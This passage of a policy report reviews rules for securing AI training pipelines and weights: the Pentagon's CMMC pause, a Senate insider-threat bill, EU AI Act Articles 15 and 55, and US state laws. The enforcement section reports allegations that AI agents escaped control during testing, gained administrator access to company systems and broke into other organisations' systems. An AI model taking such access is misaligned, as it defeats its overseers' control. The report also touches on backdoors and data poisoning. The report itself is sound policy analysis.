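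The programme started with self-assessments. From 10 November 2026, Phase II would have required many contractors and subcontractors that handle controlled information to get an assessment from an independent firm. On 13 July the department suspended this requirement. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that the department kept the self-assessments and some assessments by government staff. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) said the underlying security duties also stayed in force, including the DFARS clause on protecting controlled information.

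Officials said they suspended phase 2 of CMMC because of its cost. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs" and driving small firms away from defence work, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimated cost to small businesses of more than $7 billion. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that there were also too few assessors.

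Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests another reason: many firms had trouble meeting the standards already in their contracts. Phase II mainly added a check on existing requirements. A firm that met them would have paid for the assessment and its paperwork, while one that did not would also have had to pay for security it had already promised. The $7 billion estimate of what it would cost small firms to comply may include some of that overdue work. If so, the outside assessments were unpopular partly because they would have made firms do it.

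The department asked industry for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes Davies as saying that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform. That is modest support, because firms with complaints about a rule are especially likely to respond. Contractors also complained that officials marked controlled information inconsistently, which left them unsure what they had to protect.

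The assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that contractors followed the rules. The Cyber AB, which accredits them, defended their market-based approach as "the converse of bureaucracy" but supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in keeping outside assessments, but the firms' question is a good one, because a company that assesses itself has an incentive to grade itself generously.

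A task force was to recommend reforms by mid-September. It seems to have decided from the start that requirements should be less burdensome, because the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, reported that the task force would use the responses to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens". By 27 October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

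The cost argument is weak for AI companies like Google and OpenAI, which can afford an assessor, but stronger for start-ups and small data suppliers. The shortage of assessors would probably be worse for AI, since anyone checking a training cluster would need to understand checkpoints and schedulers as well as ordinary office networks.

Davies also criticised CMMC for checking security at a single point in time. This is especially a problem for AI training, because researchers can start new clusters at any time. Section 1513 already requires the department to evaluate commercial tools for continuous monitoring. These could detect exposed dashboards or unusual downloads of weights, but someone independent would still have to confirm that the contractor had turned them on and was reading the alerts.

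### The Senate bill of October 2026

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would require large AI contractors to disclose how they protect their models, and would offer them voluntary guidance on improving that protection. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Pentagon, subject to other conditions. The $200 million agreements of 2025 would exceed that threshold if their maximum value counts.

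The reporting half would be binding. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue regulations that require these contractors to do the following:

- describe their security policies and who has access to the weights and to training
- disclose unauthorised access to data or models, as well as theft and sabotage
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery
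- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that they are material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete

These duties clearly cover the training pipeline, and they fill part of the gap in Section 1513's coverage of contractors' own staff. A lab would have to disclose an exception for some of its employees like the one in Anthropic's 2025 standard. It would also have to report an intern's sabotage of a covered model to the Pentagon.

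The deadlines would start only when the company discovers the problem, so they would not make it find the problem sooner. Linwei Ding's uploads from Google went unnoticed for 19 months, and a 72-hour rule would not have shortened that. A duty to report also does not oblige a company to improve its security. A lab could comply by truthfully stating that every intern can change its training code, though the department would at least know this before renewing the contract.

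The other half of the bill would let contractors ignore the department's guidance. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in the House in June, develops the same idea in more detail. It proposes guidance that would identify the jobs, models and "training infrastructure" that need extra protection, and would include staff vetting, access controls and monitoring. This guidance would cover training systems more directly than Section 1513 does, but the amendment explicitly makes every measure optional for contractors.

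It makes sense to advise labs on vetting staff rather than impose a rule, since a rule that suits a classified project could exclude many of the researchers a commercial lab employs. Some of the other measures are easier to make compulsory. For example, the department could require a lab to log every copy of its weights without restricting whom it hires.

The reporting duties may be more likely to pass as part of the next National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) than as a separate bill. Basumallik and colleagues call the NDAA one of the few "must-pass" bills each year, and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes similar legislation that Banks worked on for the NDAA.

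## Requirements through law: the EU AI Act and US state laws

The Pentagon's security requirements apply only to developers that sell to it, but legislation applies whoever the customers are. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that deal with the security of AI models. The EU requires "appropriate" or "adequate" protection, while the states mainly require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. None of these laws sets a minimum on a scale like RAND's five levels.

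### Article 15: high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets detailed requirements for AI systems with high-risk uses. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding who gets a loan, and running power or water networks. A system is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, output or performance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning (which it defines as an attack on pre-trained components used in training), inputs designed to fool a model, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. Where appropriate, the developer needs measures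 to prevent, detect and respond to all of these.

For example, a company might download an open model and fine-tune it on old loan records to assess new applicants. Under Article 15, it would have to consider whether the model already contained a backdoor and whether somebody had altered the records. The company could check the model's signature and keep hashes of the records, but the article does not specify how much checking is enough. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so a small lender might need fewer than a national border agency.

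The wording fits outside attackers better than insiders. An employee with valid access, like the intern at ByteDance, is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. The general duty to secure the system would probably still apply, but a company accused of ignoring insiders could argue that the wording does not cover them.

Article 15 also deals with accidental faults separately from attacks, under robustness. Nolte and colleagues conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the robustness and cybersecurity duties both require resilience against disruptions to performance, and find shortcomings in how the Act sets out these duties. The distinction between faults and attacks is hard to apply to training, because a team with a damaged checkpoint often can't tell whether a faulty chip or a saboteur caused the damage.

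The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just before most were due to start. Systems that are high-risk because of their use now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that companies needed more time because many technical standards were still unfinished.

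A breach can then cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and some have been slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point. The deadline was August 2025.

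### Article 55: the most capable models

Article 55 matters more to a laboratory that trains large language models. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the largest Olmo 3 model, that gives:

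6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.06 × 10^24

The model was therefore at about a tenth of the threshold, so Article 55 would not normally apply to it. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

The Act requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (text reproduced by the legal site activeMind.legal). The preamble partly explains what this means. It mentions model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised access, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The preamble's passages, called recitals, aren't binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

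It is unclear whether Article 55 protects a model still in training. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those used for research or development before they are placed on it. A laboratory could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover a half-trained model. The Commission could reply that a model cannot be adequately protected on the day of its release if somebody stole or altered it a month earlier. Most large developers also train new models with the same staff, and often on the same clusters, that they use for the models they already sell, so securing only the released models would be difficult.

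The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's timetable, set out in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, delayed the article on fines until 2 August 2026, so the Commission had no power to fine developers during the first year. The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 55.

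As with Article 15, the largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The law firm Freshfields notes that only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a laboratory does not have to deal with 27 national regulators.

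### How "adequate" becomes a list of measures

An engineer cannot work out how to configure a cluster from the word "adequate" alone. The EU adds detail through a code of practice for the companies that make general-purpose models and through technical standards.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Under Article 55, developers may use the code to show that they comply until a suitable standard exists. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the duty some other way.

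The code's chapter on safety and security asks each signatory to set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The signatory then adopts the code's measures, or alternatives that achieve the same purpose. The measures include:

- keeping a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights
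- encrypting stored weights and limiting access to the people and software that need it
- running background checks on staff who could read or change the weights
- checking training data for signs of tampering
- testing the defences with simulated attacks and paying outsiders who report flaws

This list relates much more closely to attacks on training pipelines than either article does. A register of copies would have to include weights in a forgotten storage account, like those an intruder could reach through the notebooks Hawkins studied. The list's advice on checking training data is as hard to follow as NIST's.

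The code also leaves the level of protection partly to the signatory. A draft from March 2025 named RAND's level 3 as a minimum. The final version dropped the number and kept only the types of attacker, so one company might plan for a small criminal gang and another for a large one. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are free to download. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little, but it covers more models each time somebody publishes a more capable open one.

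OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that it was the first US AI company to announce it would sign the code. The Commission's first list, in August 2025, had more than two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to comply with Article 55.

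**Technical standards.** The Commission can ask Europe's standards organisations to turn a legal duty into detailed specifications. If the Commission accepts the specifications and lists them in the EU's Official Journal, they become a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the part of the law the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. Companies may choose another method, but then they have to prove that it works.

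If a listed standard required a signed record of every change to training data, a company could answer an inspector's questions about data poisoning by showing that it followed the standard. Otherwise, it would have to persuade the inspector that its own method was as good. Most companies would probably choose the standard, even though the law does not make it compulsory.

The Act's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is intended for high-risk systems under Article 15. It was still a draft in November 2026, judging by OWASP's *AI Exchange*, an open guide to AI security whose contributors say they helped to shape the standard. Following a draft gives developers no presumption of conformity with the Act. They can use it to prepare, but the requirements may change before the Commission lists the standard.

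### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first US state law on the most advanced models, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a different safety bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) recounts. SB 1047 would have required developers to put "reasonable" security protections in place before starting to train a very large model. SB 53 instead requires them to describe their protections.

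Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the EU threshold and about 95 times what the Olmo 3 model used. Since January 2026 these companies have had to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or alteration by outsiders and by their own staff. This requirement covers the training period more clearly than Article 55 does, and it mentions insiders directly.

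The company then has to follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This is a small sum for the largest developers. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million would rent 1,024 GPUs for about 20 days.

The weak point is that each company decides what to promise. One laboratory's framework might require two engineers to approve every copy of the weights, while another's might require only a password and a log entry. The first company would break the law if an engineer copied the weights alone to fix an urgent problem, even if nothing leaked. If a thief stole the second company's weights with a borrowed password, that company might not have broken any promise. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise companies not to promise much.

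Publication puts some pressure on laboratories to strengthen their frameworks, because customers, journalists and the laboratories' own staff can compare them and ask why one is weaker. This works only if the frameworks are specific, and SB 53 allows companies to remove details to protect trade secrets or security. Some of these omissions are necessary, since a full description of a laboratory's defences would help an attacker.

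California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office within 15 days. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report that a rival had copied its model and used it without hurting anyone, but might have to report the theft if the thief sold the model to criminals who then used it to hurt someone.

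New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires a published framework, but incident reports are due within 72 hours. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and that the state has already opened registration for covered companies.

The Illinois law, SB 315, starts at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find out whether a laboratory cancels leaked keys or reads its access logs. But where the law sets no level of security, the auditor has little to judge the laboratory against except the laboratory's own framework, so an audit can show that a company kept its promises even if those promises were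 weak.

| Rule | Applies from | Who decides how much security is enough | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | The developer, guided by standards once the Commission lists them | National authorities; outside assessors for some systems |
| EU Article 55 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The developer, guided by the code; the Commission can disagree | The AI Office can request information and evaluate models |
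| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer, in its framework | No regular audit; the attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer, in its framework | No annual independent audit like Illinois's |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | The developer, in its framework | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, writes that makers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies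 and covered safety, security and copyright. A company that gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying duty (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission had not announced a fine under Article 55 by early December.

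The office has stronger powers in reserve to evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that carries out the evaluations had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a letter. The EU also depends on developers to tell it when something goes wrong. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

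The first public accusation under California's SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with such laws (Nolan, 2026). It blamed ambiguous wording in its framework, which it said it had tried to clarify in the model's safety report. The state's justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about the release of a finished model, but a vague promise to protect weights could lead to a similar one.

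California's suit against OpenAI of 16 November 2026 does not appear to be based on a security duty like the one in SB 53. The cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes.

However, the allegations concern the security of OpenAI's development systems. The state accuses the company of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that in one case groups of agents gained administrator access to critical company systems. An intruder with that access could probably have reached training code or weights.

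OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If the state wins, it will show that older laws can be used to punish poor security without an AI-specific statute. But the ruling would come after the damage, and other developers would have to work out from it what they should have done.

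By early December, there was no public case under any of these laws over stolen weights or poisoned training data. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and Article 15 would not apply for another year, so it is too early to judge whether the rules make training pipelines safer.

### Objections to binding rules

**Rules become outdated quickly.** Attackers change their methods faster than legislators can amend a law. A law passed in 2025 might reasonably have required error-correcting memory on shared GPUs, but a year later a new attack defeated that protection on some workstation cards. As companies use more computing power, a computing-power threshold that once covered a few exceptional models also comes to cover ordinary ones.

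The EU keeps the law general and puts the details in codes and standards, which are easier to revise. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament. This keeps the law from going out of date, but companies have to wait for the details, and the EU had to postpone Article 15 partly because the standards were late. Some security advice stays useful longer than the rest. Requiring a login for any service that can run code was good advice when researchers reported Ray's open dashboard in 2023, and it still is. A legislature could safely write a few such basics into law and leave the rest to standards.

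**Rules favour large firms.** A company with thousands of employees can hire a compliance team, while the four people who trained the German and English model could hardly spare one person. Overlapping laws make this worse. In 2025, OpenAI urged California to avoid duplicating the EU's code, which it said already contained many of the requirements the state was considering. A large company has its own reasons to ask for fewer rules, but duplication does burden firms, especially small ones.

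Legislators have mostly answered this by exempting small developers. California's $500 million revenue threshold exempts start-ups and universities from the main duties, and the EU's 2026 amendment extended simpler paperwork and lower penalties to more mid-sized companies. These exemptions leave a gap, because a start-up with little revenue can train a very capable model, whose weights are as useful to a thief as those of a large company. The rules also don't cover suppliers such as LiteLLM and Mercor, which are not known for training large models.

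**A company can satisfy the rules on paper without being secure.** It can write an excellent framework and still leave a master key active for months. Google would probably have done well in a written assessment while Linwei Ding was copying its files. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers complain that the EU's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

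Supporters of regulation can reply that written commitments have some value even before anyone checks them. An employee can report a specific breach, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A prosecutor can compare the commitments with what the company did. The watchdog was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published it.

This reply is convincing only if someone eventually checks the documents against the actual systems. The AI Office can evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, which would help it measure what the model can do but would not show whether an ordinary employee can copy the weights. An auditor in Illinois could test this by asking to watch an employee try.
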